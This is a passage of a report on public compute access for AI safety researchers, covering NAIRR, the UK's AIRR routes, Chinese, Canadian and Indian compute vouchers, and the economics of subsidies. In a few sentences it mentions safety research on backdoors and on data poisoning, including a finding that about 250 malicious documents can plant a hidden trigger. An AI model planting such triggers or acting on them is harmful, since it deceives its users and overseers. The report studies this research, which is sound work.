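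A reasonable narrow rule is to count a project as AI safety research if its main aim is to measure, explain or prevent harmful behaviour by an AI model. Of the seven first-round topics the Department of Energy describes, only the safety and security of language models clearly meets this rule. Including data protection would raise the count to four, adding two topics on privacy and one on the security of medical images. The other three topics are permafrost, aquatic science and agricultural pests, although the call's main theme was trustworthy AI.

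Antypas highlighted four later projects in April 2025. One, on removing backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), meets the narrow rule. Another, on whether language models remain accurate and robust after compression, counts only under a broader definition. The other two were about farming and wildfires.

These examples can't show what share of all projects concern safety, because officials probably chose them to illustrate NAIRR's range. A funder could calculate that share from the titles and abstracts that NAIRR publishes. Two people should classify the projects separately and report how often they disagree, because borderline cases such as privacy and robustness could change the result greatly.

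### How much compute the pilot has to give

CSET estimated the capacity of the pilot's first six resources at 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations a second), which is equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. The providers had set aside only part of their machines' time for NAIRR. After adjusting for this, CSET put the total compute at about 3.26 × 10²⁴ operations.

At full speed, the six resources would complete that many operations in about ten days, so the pilot had the equivalent of 5,000 H100s for ten days, or 1.2 million H100-hours. Spread over the six months that the first projects were meant to last, this is about 270 H100s running continuously.

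This is still a lot of compute for independent researchers. If the first 35 projects had shared it equally, each would have received about 34,000 H100-hours, more than three times UKRI's 10,000-hour awards. But it is very little compared with what the leading companies use. Even if every chip had run at peak speed, the total would have been a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-5.

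NAIRR has added many machines since then, so CSET's figure is out of date. The 2025 catalogue lists 1,360 H100-class chips, but that count can't replace CSET's figure because researchers outside NAIRR also use some of the machines, and the catalogue doesn't give NAIRR's share of the machine time.

### An applicant's chances

NSF's director said in May 2024 that reviewers had rated 50 projects positively but that there weren't enough resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. If the 35 projects selected in this first round were among those 50, about 15 positively rated projects missed out.

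By April 2025 NAIRR had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, or a little under 60%. The final success rate may have been higher, since some requests were probably still under review. NSF funded only 19% of grant proposals in the 2025 financial year, according to Allen and Taufer. A NAIRR application is shorter than an NSF grant application and more likely to succeed, although an approved project may get fewer hours than it asked for.

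The pilot has grown quickly. When NSF announced the operations centre in September 2026, it counted over 800 research projects in total. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations* (Bruch, 2026) reports about 900 research teams and educators, in all 50 states. The higher figure presumably includes university courses, which have their own application route.

Access can be uneven even though NAIRR reaches every state, since one project in each would be enough to do that. NAIRR relies partly on the older NSF machines, where, as noted earlier, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up most of the users and used most of the time. Allen and Taufer's figures imply that the average user at one of those universities used only about a fifth more time than the average user elsewhere, so most of the imbalance came from those universities having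 more users.

Some of it reflects where researchers work. But Gil and Jha found that many AI researchers didn't know about the national machines or felt uncomfortable competing for them. Smaller universities often had nobody to help with an application. If small safety nonprofits have the same problem, a funder could help them cheaply by paying an experienced user to advise on estimates and test runs. That might bring in more new applicants than adding chips would.

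### What the $35 million pays for

In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run the NAIRR Operations Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. According to Bruch, the centre will build a new portal, coordinate the providers, train and support users, and gradually take over work from the pilot. It will also set up a forum where users can ask for changes.

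NSF ruled out using the award to buy or run the main computers, carry out research projects, or hold competitions to choose and fund new resources, so the hardware and its GPU-hours have to come from other budgets. One source is the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a $457 million project led by the Texas centre, which NSF expects to begin operating in the 2027 financial year. NAIRR's users will share it with other US researchers.

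An operations centre could still help safety researchers, particularly if they lack experience with supercomputers. Better support would let them waste fewer hours and start sooner. But if more people apply and the supply of chips stays the same, each applicant's chances will fall.

NSF will review the centre's performance after two years. It may renew the award for another five years, depending on performance, NAIRR's priorities and the money available.

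### Whether Congress has authorised NAIRR

A 2020 law created the task force that planned NAIRR, but it didn't establish NAIRR itself or authorise money for it. The AI Alliance, whose members include IBM and Red Hat, mentions a bill before Congress to establish NAIRR at its full intended scale. In announcing the Operations Center, neither NSF nor Bruch cites a law establishing NAIRR or gives an annual budget for NAIRR as a whole. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended the centre, which suggests some political support but doesn't guarantee money for computers.

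The clearest figures for the pilot's funding come from UIDP, an organisation that promotes cooperation between universities and companies. It reported that NSF had invested $30 million and that industry was contributing $80 million a year in kind. NAIRR had made just over 340 awards at the time, which dates the figures to around early 2025. The value of the donations is uncertain, because a company may count its credits at list price even if the computing costs it much less.

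If those proportions still hold, the supply of compute and model access depends heavily on companies that can withdraw their offers, and some cloud offers are paused. A safety team planning a multi-year study should count on each NAIRR award for only one year and avoid relying on a single company's credits for the whole study.

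## Applying to the UK AI Research Resource

AIRR, the British counterpart to NAIRR, mainly offers GPU-hours. Its awards include no money or API credits, so it suits projects that work with open-weight models and already have funding for their staff. In late 2026, a university group or safety nonprofit can apply for a small award at any time but must wait for a new call to apply for a large one.

### Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith

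AIRR opened in July 2025 with two machines. Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each combining a GPU of the H100's generation with a general-purpose processor. It has 1,362 nodes, each with four chips and about 864 gigabytes of memory, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, had 1,024 Intel GPUs and supported more than 350 projects before Cambridge replaced it with Zenith, according to Cambridge University Hospitals. UKRI removed Dawn from its application routes and added Zenith on 15 October 2026.

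Zenith uses AMD's MI355X chips, which *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (insideHPC, 2026) describes as the first of their kind for AIRR users. Applicants therefore have to choose between Nvidia and AMD chips, and the choice affects how much of their software will work.

Most safety researchers write their code with PyTorch, a free library for building neural networks that runs on both AMD and Nvidia chips. Problems usually come from add-ons, because many tools that speed up training or text generation contain code for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, which doesn't run on AMD chips. A team that relies on such a tool needs an AMD version of it. Isambard-AI runs CUDA, but its general-purpose processors use the Arm design instead of the x86 design found in most servers. Teams using it have to recompile any x86 software, which could take up the first days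 of a short award.

Zenith's chips take extra work to use, but they are faster and have more memory. By the manufacturers' specifications, an MI355X has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, yet UKRI offers the same number of hours on either machine. At the same utilisation, one of the 20,000-hour pre-training runs by Tice and colleagues would take about 8,000 hours on Zenith, which fits within a 10,000-hour award. A team that has never used AMD chips may not reach the same utilisation.

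The government promised to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030 but had delivered little of that expansion by late 2026. In April the minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that both machines had the same number of chips as at launch, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Zenith is the main addition since then. The University of Cambridge had expected £36 million of public money to increase its AIRR capacity sixfold by spring 2026, about half a year before UKRI opened Zenith to applicants.

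In its *Expression of Interest* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) asked for organisations willing to host the next large machine, a £750 million supercomputer. The first part should open in early 2028 and the rest in the 2029/30 financial year. Its designers want it to run AI agents on a large scale, which would suit long agentic evaluations of open-weight models.

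### Which routes are open

The table lists the routes into AIRR and converts each award into the number of GPUs it would keep running day and night.

| Route | Size of award | Time limit | Equivalent in continuous use | Who can apply | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 4.6 GPUs | Universities, research bodies, charities, nonprofits and firms | Open |
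| Rapid Access | Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | 3 months | 9 GPUs | Small and medium-sized firms | Open |
| Innovator | 50,000 to 150,000 GPU-hours | 6 months | 11 to 34 GPUs | As for Gateway | Closed in January 2026 |
| Open access call | 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours | 6 or 12 months | 160 GPUs for the largest award over a year | Researchers and developers at UK organisations | Closed in July 2026 |
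| Cloud access call | Up to £400,000 of cloud credits | Not stated | Depends on the supplier's price | Small and medium-sized firms | Closed in July 2026 |
| Sovereign AI offer | Up to 1 million GPU-hours | Not stated | 114 GPUs if spread over a year | Start-ups doing AI research in the UK | Open |

The government's current guide, *AI Research Resource*, lists only Gateway and Rapid Access. Start-ups can also apply to Sovereign AI, a government programme that invests in British AI companies. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs Isambard-AI, cannot grant time or extend a project. BriCS's *Applying for Access* also mentions a separate allocation for permanent academic staff at Bristol, with awards much smaller than Gateway's.

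All projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*. A safety team's application therefore needs to name a benefit to the UK, even if the team thinks of its work as benefiting everyone.

### Applying for a small award

A Gateway applicant fills in an online form and uploads two documents. Assessors score only the document that answers the assessment questions. UKRI rejects applications that contain links to outside websites, so a team can't rely on a published paper or a code repository to explain its method.

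A member of the delivery team then gives the application what UKRI calls a "light touch" review. The reviewer checks three things:

- whether the project fits AIRR and uses AI in a new way
- what it will produce, and who will benefit
- how it supports the government's industrial strategy, its missions or another policy priority

A safety team may find the third hardest. The missions include economic growth and the health service, and the industrial strategy covers sectors such as defence and digital technology. "Other relevant policy priorities" could include AI security, since the government funds an institute to study it.

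UKRI awards hours every two weeks and aims to give successful applicants access about a month after they apply. If good applications compete for the same hours, UKRI prioritises people who have never used AIRR. This helps small safety organisations, few of which have used a national supercomputer. UKRI doesn't carry unsuccessful applications over to the next round, but researchers can submit as many as they like, as long as each one stands alone.

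Applicants can ask for a start date up to a month after they apply, but UKRI grants extensions only in exceptional circumstances. BriCS offers no general access for testing code beforehand, so researchers will probably use part of a first award to get the software working.

A team that has used over 90% of its hours can ask once for another 50%. But a team running 4.6 GPUs continuously would reach 90% with only nine days left. To use the remaining 1,000 hours and the extra 5,000, it would have to run 27 GPUs continuously until the deadline. A team that wants the full 15,000 hours should plan to use most of the original award in the first two months.

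Rapid Access has the same three-month limit and top-up rule but is quicker, with UKRI reviewing applications weekly and aiming to provide access within two weeks. UKRI designed the route for firms developing AI products that are not yet on sale. A start-up building software to monitor AI agents could apply, but a nonprofit studying why agents deceive people would be a poor fit even if it were registered as a company.

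### Applying for a large award

Innovator awards could be large enough for the full pre-training study costed earlier. Their total budget was 2 million hours, enough for 13 of the largest awards or 40 of the smallest. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Dawn AIRR supercomputers* said that applicants should already have used a Gateway or Rapid Access award. If they hadn't, UKRI would hold back most of their hours until they showed in the first month that the project was feasible at scale, for example by using at least 10,000 GPU-hours. Using that many in a month takes about 14 GPUs running continuously.

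In July 2026 the *AI open access call* offered much more compute, up to 8 million GPU-hours. That is about 17% of what Isambard-AI would provide in a year if every chip ran without a break, and enough for 160 awards of the minimum size or five of the maximum. The call also took over the general AI topics that Innovator had covered.

Usage quotas spread a winning team's work over the life of its project, so the team can't assume that it will get hundreds of GPUs for the week before a conference deadline. The government may also pause a project to make room for urgent national work, though it promises as much notice as possible.

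Applicants had to show that they had used GPUs before and that their research could progress only with more. A team can make this case with records from a Gateway award that show how long each run took and which experiments it had to leave out. The leader of an academic project must also be a lecturer or equivalent, which excludes most doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Gateway has no such requirement and lets research software engineers lead projects.

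### Peer scoring and partial randomisation

Applicants for both of the larger routes scored each other's proposals, a method UKRI calls distributed peer review. The November 2025 version of *AIRR Innovator route (UKRI guidance)* had specified two reviewers from the AI and high-performance computing community, but UKRI switched Innovator to distributed peer review on 8 December, partway through the call and less than six weeks before the deadline.

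Each applicant to the 2026 call reviews up to five other proposals within three to four weeks. UKRI's *Additional Information* (2026) asks for at least 250 words and a score of one to five stars for each proposal. A five-star proposal meets every criterion exceptionally well and has no weaknesses, while a three-star proposal meets most criteria acceptably. Reviewers may not use generative AI. UKRI rejects the proposals of reviewers who miss the deadline or give unfairly low scores. It divides applicants into pools so that the scores they give do not affect the ranking of their own proposals.

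UKRI then sorts the proposals into three tiers. Top-tier proposals get hours first. If there aren't enough hours for all of them, UKRI chooses among them by lottery, which it calls partial randomisation. Any remaining hours go to the middle tier, again by lottery if there aren't enough. Bottom-tier proposals get none. The randomisation is "partial" because a proposal has to score well to enter the lottery.

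Suppose a pool has 500,000 GPU-hours and every proposal asks for 100,000. If three proposals are in the top tier and eight are in the middle tier, all three top-tier proposals win, and each middle-tier proposal has a one-in-four chance of getting one of the two remaining awards. But if ten proposals reach the top tier, only five can win and the middle tier gets nothing. UKRI doesn't say exactly how it combines scores with chance inside a tier, or how it treats proposals of different sizes.

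The case for a draw is that reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one, but not the twentieth best from the twenty-first. A draw also gives UKRI similar groups of winners and losers, which an evaluator could compare to measure what the compute hours achieved. Applicants whose proposals are good enough for the top tier may gain little from another week of polishing, and rejection is weaker evidence of poor quality than it would be under a strict ranking.

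Peer scoring takes up applicants' time. If each review takes half a day, five reviews use about $2,100 of a researcher's time at the rate in Geodesic's budget. That is little compared with an award worth at least $175,000 at $3.50 an hour, but applicants who win nothing spend the time too. UKRI also tells reviewers that they may have to judge proposals from unfamiliar disciplines. An expert in nuclear fusion may not know why anyone would deliberately train a model to sabotage code, so a safety team's proposal needs to explain this in plain terms. Reviewers must keep what they read confidential, but a team with a new way of defeating safeguards should still leave out the details.

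### Subsidy limits for nonprofits

The 70% limit on compute for small nonprofits comes from British subsidy rules. The limit is lower for larger organisations and for experimental development, and universities are exempt.

| Size of organisation | Feasibility study or industrial research | Experimental development |
|---|---|---|
| Micro or small | 70% | 45% |
| Medium | 60% | 35% |
| Large | 50% | 25% |

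The guidance for Gateway and the open access call reserves fundamental research for research organisations. A charity that UKRI doesn't recognise as one therefore has to present its safety study as one of the other kinds of work, which are subject to these limits.

A project of moderate size can usually meet the requirement for other spending through wages. If UKRI accepted Geodesic's $330,000 wage bill for six months as an eligible cost and valued a GPU-hour at $3.50, a small organisation doing industrial research could receive up to 220,000 hours. For experimental development, the limit would be about 77,000. The largest award in the open access call would be too big for such a team, because 1.4 million hours at the 70% rate would require $2.1 million of other spending.

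### Offers for start-ups

A safety researcher who founds a company can apply for much more compute than a nonprofit can. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment* provides up to 1 million GPU-hours per start-up, 100 times the Gateway limit. "Trust & assurance" is one of its six focus areas. Sovereign AI accepts only a small number of companies, and judges them on their importance to British capability, their growth plans, the quality of their research and whether they need a lot of compute.

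Sovereign AI also runs a procurement scheme worth up to £100 million, which pays companies to solve problems for the government. Unlike GPU-hours, this money can cover wages. One of the scheme's first four challenges is to find ways to manage the risks of AI agents.

Both offers favour work that can become a business. A company might sell a tool that detects unsafe behaviour in agents, but nobody is likely to buy a replication showing that a well-known safety method fails.

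The *Cloud access call* was also for firms only. It aimed to give about 20 projects up to £400,000 each in credits with approved cloud providers, along with help from research software engineers. Assessors scored national benefit, likely impact, the difference the support would make and the team's ability to deliver. If too many firms applied, the strongest would enter a ballot. The call was open for one week, from 17 to 24 July 2026, so only firms with a project ready could easily have applied.

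### Where safety fits

Safety was one of the original reasons for funding Isambard-AI. The government's grant to the University of Bristol began in October 2023, shortly before the first international AI safety summit. BriCS's *Isambard AI Project Description* lists research on "frontier risk mitigation, particularly AI safety" among the grant's purposes.

The large calls have prioritised areas other than AI safety. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* of 2025 invited proposals in fundamental AI research (especially AI that acts in the physical world), biosciences, materials discovery, and defence and national security, but didn't list AI safety. A safety team could have applied under fundamental research, but would have had no advantage over teams working on robots.

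Later that year, the *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered between 200,000 and 1 million GPU-hours for AI in science, with priorities such as nuclear fusion and medical research. The 2026 open access call kept those priorities, and fit with them was part of its first criterion. Its best option for a safety team was "AI for scientific discovery", which included new algorithms and software tools. A new interpretability method might have qualified, but a study of how often models deceive their users would have been much harder to fit in.

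Gateway is more open to safety research. UKRI's examples of suitable topics include algorithms that resist adversarial attacks, explain their decisions clearly or reduce bias. Much technical safety work fits that description, though UKRI doesn't call it "safety".

Competition is strong on every route. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) reports that Isambard-AI supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, and that every call was oversubscribed. UKRI doesn't appear to publish success rates, so applicants can't easily estimate their chances.

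### Outside safety work on Isambard-AI

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has its own supply of AIRR time. Slides from a cybersecurity workshop, hosted by the UK research council STFC (2024), already listed the institute separately from the schemes for researchers. In a 2025 statement published by the UK Parliament, ministers promised AISI dedicated access. The trade association techUK welcomed the plan but wanted more detail about the new way of allocating compute. The government doesn't appear to have published AISI's share since then.

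Geodesic's case gives a rough idea of how much compute AISI can pass on. At $3.00 an hour, its $500,000 of H100 time in early 2026 would be about 167,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 17 Gateway awards. If all of it was on Isambard-AI, Geodesic, a nonprofit, had about 1.4% of the machine's capacity for three months.

Two of the ten projects that the University of Bristol described from Isambard-AI's first year are about AI security, and AISI took part in both. One is the study by Tice and colleagues, in which training on extra documents about well-behaved AI cut a model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. The other, by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that about 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden trigger, almost regardless of the model's size. Only the Tice study was led by an independent group. Ten hand-picked examples can't show what share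 of AIRR's time goes to safety.

A later Geodesic study, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026), also depended on several supporters. AISI arranged time on Isambard-AI, Coefficient Giving provided money, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave API credits. The study tried to confine a model's bad behaviour to a special training context, with mixed results.

There is less evidence of safety work done without AISI's help. *MoRFI* (2026), an interpretability paper based on sparse autoencoders, credits AIRR for its time on Isambard-AI and is meant partly to make language models safer. It doesn't mention AISI or say which route the team used. It is a borderline case under the narrow definition applied to NAIRR's projects, because its main aim is to explain how models behave in general.

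An independent team that needs more compute than a Gateway award provides therefore has a better chance with AISI than with a call designed for fusion and medicine. AISI's Alignment Project, which can provide money as well as compute, is the obvious place to apply first.

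## Compute vouchers and subsidised cloud time

A government with no supercomputer to share can subsidise compute by paying part of a user's bill from a commercial supplier. China's cities, Canada and India do this. Their schemes are mostly for companies, and users normally have to pay a share in cash, so few independent safety researchers can benefit from them. A safety funder could use the same mechanism with different eligibility rules.

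### From award to invoice

Shenzhen, in southern China, issues vouchers for training AI models. The city's science and technology innovation bureau (深圳市科技创新局) publishes a guide to each stage of the process, and together the guides describe five steps.

1. The bureau approves suppliers. Its supplier guide, 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券“服务机构入库”项目申请指南* (2025), requires a telecoms licence, at least 300 petaFLOPS of capacity (about 300 H100s) and a system that logs usage.
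2. The user signs a contract with an approved supplier and sends it to the bureau. The application guide, 深圳市科技创新局's *2025年度第二批深圳市训力券申请指南* (2025), also asks for audited accounts and proof that the project lead and two colleagues work full-time in Shenzhen.
3. The bureau decides within 60 working days. A voucher covers up to 50% of the contract, or 60% for a firm less than a year old. No user can get more than ¥10 million a year, or about $1.4 million at 7 yuan to the dollar.
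4. The user trains its model and pays its own share of the bill.
5. The supplier claims the city's share. The redemption guide, 深圳市科技创新局's *2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南* (2026), asks for invoices, bank records and evidence of what the training produced. This review can take another 60 working days.

The city pays a percentage of the final bill, not of the original contract. If a user signs a contract for ¥2 million but spends only ¥1.4 million, a 50% voucher pays ¥700,000. The voucher expires with the contract, and the supplier can redeem it only once.

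In Shenzhen the supplier waits for the city to pay, whereas in Canada the user must pay the whole bill first and then claim a refund, which is much harder for a small organisation.

A voucher gives researchers more choice than time on a state-owned machine does. They can pick a chip that runs their existing software and avoid the queue on a shared computer. But a voucher is worth a sum of money, so it buys less when GPU prices rise, as a cash grant does. An allocation of machine time doesn't have this problem. Voucher users also usually have to pay part of the bill.

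### Shenzhen and Shanghai

In Shenzhen, firms, universities and research institutes can apply if they have their own legal personality. A safety group at a local university could therefore apply through the university. A nonprofit would have to count as a research institute, and an individual can't apply.

The minimum compute spend of ¥500,000 a year (about $70,000) is a bigger obstacle. That would buy 20,000 H100-hours, 25 times what the interpretability project costed earlier would need.

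The voucher also pays only for training and for running a model to check the results of that training. Evaluating somebody else's model through an API would not qualify. 深圳市科技创新局's *2024年度深圳市训力券申请指南* (2024), which set the previous year's rules, also let vouchers pay for AI model services, but only to develop and promote applications. It set a limit of ¥3 million a year, so the scheme has since moved towards larger users.

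Shanghai has separate vouchers for compute, models and training data. In July 2025 the city's economy and information technology commission (上海市经济和信息化委员会) announced ¥600 million of compute vouchers and ¥300 million of model vouchers in *上海市经济信息化委关于印发《上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施》的通知*. The compute vouchers normally cover up to 30% of the rent, but the city and its districts can together cover up to 100% for a year for small, early-stage users. The model vouchers cover up to half the cost of API calls or of installing a model privately, with a limit of ¥5 million.

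A voucher for API calls could help safety evaluators, but Shanghai's is meant to encourage the use of models in particular industries. A team testing a model before a hospital adopts it might qualify, but a general study of whether models deceive their users would be hard to justify under the scheme.

The 2026 call, 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026), is open to organisations in Shanghai that develop or apply AI models and agents and can bear civil liability in their own right. The terms neither name nor exclude universities and nonprofits, but the forms are written for companies and require applicants to list their three largest shareholders. One-person companies are one of the priority areas, so an unaffiliated researcher might qualify by registering one.

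Other Chinese schemes are more explicit. Jiangxi province's (江西省) rules, for example, name universities and research institutes alongside firms. Shanghai and Shenzhen don't appear to publish what share of their vouchers users have redeemed, so the size of their budgets is a poor guide to uptake.

### Canada's AI Compute Access Fund

Canada's C$300 million fund excludes nearly all independent safety researchers. According to the *Program Guide* (2025) from ISED, the federal department for innovation and industry, the fund pays two-thirds of the cost of Canadian cloud computing. It pays half the cost of foreign services, but only until the end of March 2027. Projects must have eligible costs of between C$100,000 and C$5 million.

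Applicants must be for-profit companies with fewer than 500 full-time staff and a research team in Canada. They also need revenue or at least a Series A investment, usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital. Universities and nonprofits can take part only as partners in a company-led project, and individuals can't apply. The fund makes an exception for some unincorporated Indigenous businesses, but they too must be for-profit.

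ISED reserves non-repayable funding for projects with strong benefits to Canada and may offer loans to those with weaker benefits. A start-up selling safety tests could repay a loan if it had customers or investors, but a team that intends to give its findings away could not.

The fund has also been slow to make awards. Applications closed on 31 July 2025, and ISED aimed to decide within 90 business days, or by early December. In May 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced 44 projects worth C$66 million, which is 22% of the fund and an average of C$1.5 million per project. Some winners may have heard earlier, but officials were still assessing other applications. A safety team that applied to study a new model could have found the model out of date before getting an answer.

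Canadian academics may benefit more from a planned national supercomputer. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches national initiative to build large-scale AI supercomputing capacity* (2026) says the supercomputer will serve researchers as well as industry.

### India's subsidised GPU portal

India's scheme is the most open to individual researchers. The government invites cloud companies to bid, lists the approved ones on a portal and pays up to 40% of an eligible user's bill. It pays the full bill for selected companies building foundation models, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

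The portal's operator, IndiaAI, accepts researchers, academics, students, start-ups, other small firms and government bodies. It automatically approves requests for fewer than 5,000 GPU-hours once it has verified the user. A committee considers larger requests each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. Approval then lapses if the user does not start within 30 days.

IndiaAI also requires researchers to have an h-index of 5 (five papers with at least five citations each), 150 citations in total, or a paper in an AI or related journal with an impact factor above 2.5. These tests suit established academics better than newcomers to safety research, who often publish at conferences or online. There is no category for nonprofits, and the legal forms listed for start-ups are all commercial. A qualified researcher at a nonprofit might be able to apply personally, but should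 check first.

IndiaAI's advertised price is about ₹65 per GPU-hour, or roughly 70 US cents, but some chips cost far more. Its *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* (2026) lists a machine with eight A100s at about ₹3,176 an hour on demand, which is ₹397 per chip. After a 40% discount, each chip would still cost ₹238 an hour, or about $2.60 at 90 rupees to the dollar. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's peak speed, so renting an H100 on the open market for $3.50 an hour could be the better deal.

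Uptake has been low for the number of chips available. The Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India* (2026) reports that the portal had just over 300 users in February and that 15,114 of its roughly 40,000 GPUs were in use. The think tank suspects that slow approvals are the cause. It proposes vouchers that users could spend on any compatible cloud if they publish their models and data. That condition would need an exception for safety teams that deliberately train dangerous models.

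Academics have received a small share of the awards. Of 190 projects approved by March 2026, 27 were with academics and researchers and 78 with government bodies, according to IANS (2026). These figures don't show how many academics applied or how many GPU-hours each group received.

### Who can use each scheme

Europe mainly offers free supercomputer time rather than vouchers. EuroHPC, through which the EU and its member states buy supercomputers, gives start-ups and small firms access to these machines under its AI Factories programme. University researchers have had a separate call for scientific work. A European safety nonprofit should check whether EuroHPC would treat it as a research organisation before writing a proposal.

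| Scheme | Public share | University safety group | Safety nonprofit | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen compute voucher | Up to 50%, or 60% for new firms | Yes, if it spends ¥500,000 a year | Only if it counts as a research institute | No |
| Shanghai compute voucher | Up to 30%, with more for small, early-stage users | Not excluded, but the forms assume a company | Not excluded, but the forms assume a company | Possibly, by forming a company |
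| Canada's fund | Two-thirds, or half for foreign services | Only as a company's partner | Only as a company's partner | No |
| India's portal | Up to 40% for most users | Yes, if the researcher meets the publication test | No category of its own | Researchers with a publication record, and students |
| EuroHPC AI Factories | Free time | Through a separate science call | Depends on its status | Unlikely |

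### A nonprofit with $10,000 and a 50% voucher

Suppose a nonprofit needs $40,000 of compute, or about 11,400 H100-hours at $3.50 each. It has $10,000 in cash and wins a voucher that pays half of every bill, up to a total of $20,000. Its cash can match only $10,000 of the voucher, so it gets $20,000 of compute, half of what it needs, and the rest of the voucher expires.

The general formula, as long as the voucher's limit is high enough, is:

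- Compute the user can buy = cash ÷ (1 − public share)

| Public share of the bill | Compute that $10,000 in cash can buy |
|---|---|
| 30% | $14,300 |
| 50% | $20,000 |
| 60% | $25,000 |
| Two-thirds | $30,000 |
| 75% | $40,000 |

The nonprofit would therefore need a 75% subsidy to complete its project. With the 50% voucher it gets 5,700 GPU-hours, enough for two of the four versions in the study of the last tenth of pre-training. Two versions might be enough to compare a treatment with a control, but not to find out which part of the treatment worked.

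The nonprofit does worse if it has to pay first and claim the money back, as in Canada. It spends its $10,000 and gets $5,000 back, then spends that and gets $2,500, and so on. After four rounds it has bought $18,750 of compute. Canadian firms can usually claim once a quarter, and ISED aims to review each claim within 30 business days. At that pace the fourth round would begin more than a year after the first. If the supplier waited for the state's share, the nonprofit could buy the full $20,000 of compute at once.

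A philanthropist could solve the problem by giving the nonprofit another $10,000, which would release the unused half of the voucher, so each donated dollar would buy two dollars of compute. But the nonprofit would still have to find its own $10,000, which would otherwise pay a researcher for more than two weeks. The British rules for AIRR make the nonprofit's share easier to meet because wages can count towards it.

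Real schemes could also reject the project for being too small. The $40,000 it needs is below the minimum in both Shenzhen and Canada.

### How subsidies leak to suppliers and resellers

A subsidy can raise prices if suppliers know that users pay only part of the bill. Suppose a supplier raises its H100 price from $3.50 to $4.20 an hour for voucher holders. With a 50% voucher, a user's cost falls from $3.50 to $2.10 instead of $1.75, and the state pays the other $2.10. The supplier receives an extra 70 cents an hour for the same service. Such increases are more likely when a scheme has few approved suppliers or when chips are scarce. A funder can check for them by comparing voucher holders' prices with what other customers pay for the same chip and rental period.

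India tries to prevent this by setting prices through a tender before users arrive. The average winning price was ₹115 per GPU-hour before the 40% subsidy, according to a government answer published by the Rajya Sabha (2025), India's upper house. But if market prices rise well above the fixed prices, suppliers have a reason to give their best chips to customers who pay more.

Vouchers also create an incentive to resell compute. Someone who pays $1.75 for an H100-hour could rent it to another company for $3.00 and make $1.25. Linked companies can also sign a sham contract, in which the supplier bills ¥1 million, collects ¥500,000 from the city, and secretly returns the user's ¥500,000, perhaps without running any jobs.

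Shenzhen and Shanghai ban deals between linked companies and ask for proof of payment. Shanghai's applicants must also declare that they used everything they rented for their own work, and list the start and end of each job to the second. Reviewers can ask to see the original log for any entry. The sample form shows 128 chips rented for 90 days, or 11,520 chip-days, of which the user's jobs used 10,190. Such records can reveal chips that sat idle or jobs that never ran. They are less useful for detecting resale, because a log may not show whom a job was run for.

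These checks take a small team a lot of time. Shanghai's forms require an accountant's report that matches contracts, invoices and bank payments. For an award of a few thousand dollars, the audit could cost more than the money that would be lost to fraud.

### Unspent vouchers and tied users

A voucher may go unspent because the holder couldn't afford the co-payment, as in the example above, because the project was late, or because the approved suppliers had no chips available. The spending records look the same in each case, so the funder has to ask what happened.

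Award totals can hide how much subsidy goes unused. IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* put the subsidy allocated at about ₹1,326 crore (₹13.3 billion) in May 2026. Outlook Business reported that India had paid out about ₹112 crore, but that figure dates from when the portal had fewer GPUs, so the two can't be used to calculate a redemption rate. A scheme should publish awards and payments for the same date, and track each year's awards until they expire.

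Vouchers should tie users to one company less than cloud credits do, including the credits that companies donate to NAIRR. But voucher rules can narrow the choice of supplier. Shenzhen's users must choose from a local list, and Canada will stop paying for foreign services from April 2027. Canada also won't cover the data transfer fees that many clouds charge customers for moving their data elsewhere. If most voucher holders stay with their first supplier even when others are cheaper, a funder should find out whether the cost of moving is the reason.

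### Compute that users would have bought anyway

A voucher adds nothing to research if the user would have bought the same compute without it. Suppose ten firms each get a 50% voucher for $100,000 of compute, and without it six would have paid the full price and four would have bought none. The state spends $500,000 and adds only $400,000 of compute, so each extra dollar of compute costs it $1.25. The six firms that would have paid full price save a total of $300,000, which they can spend on anything.

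The existing schemes seem prone to subsidising purchases that firms would have made anyway. Canada requires applicants to have a compute contract, an invoice or similar paperwork in place or in progress. Shenzhen's October 2025 call accepted some contracts signed as early as December 2024. Both rules help to show that a project is real, but they also favour firms that had already decided to buy.

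The best evidence on how often a voucher changes what its recipient does comes from innovation vouchers, which pay for small firms to buy research or advice. In 2004 the Dutch government gave out 100 vouchers, each worth up to €7,500, by lottery among more than 1,000 applicants. *Do Innovation Vouchers Help SMEs to Cross the Bridge towards Science?* (Cornet, Vroomen and van der Steeg, 2006) compared winners with losers and concluded that, out of every ten vouchers, eight paid for a project the firm would not otherwise have commissioned, one paid for a project that would have gone ahead anyway, and one went unused.

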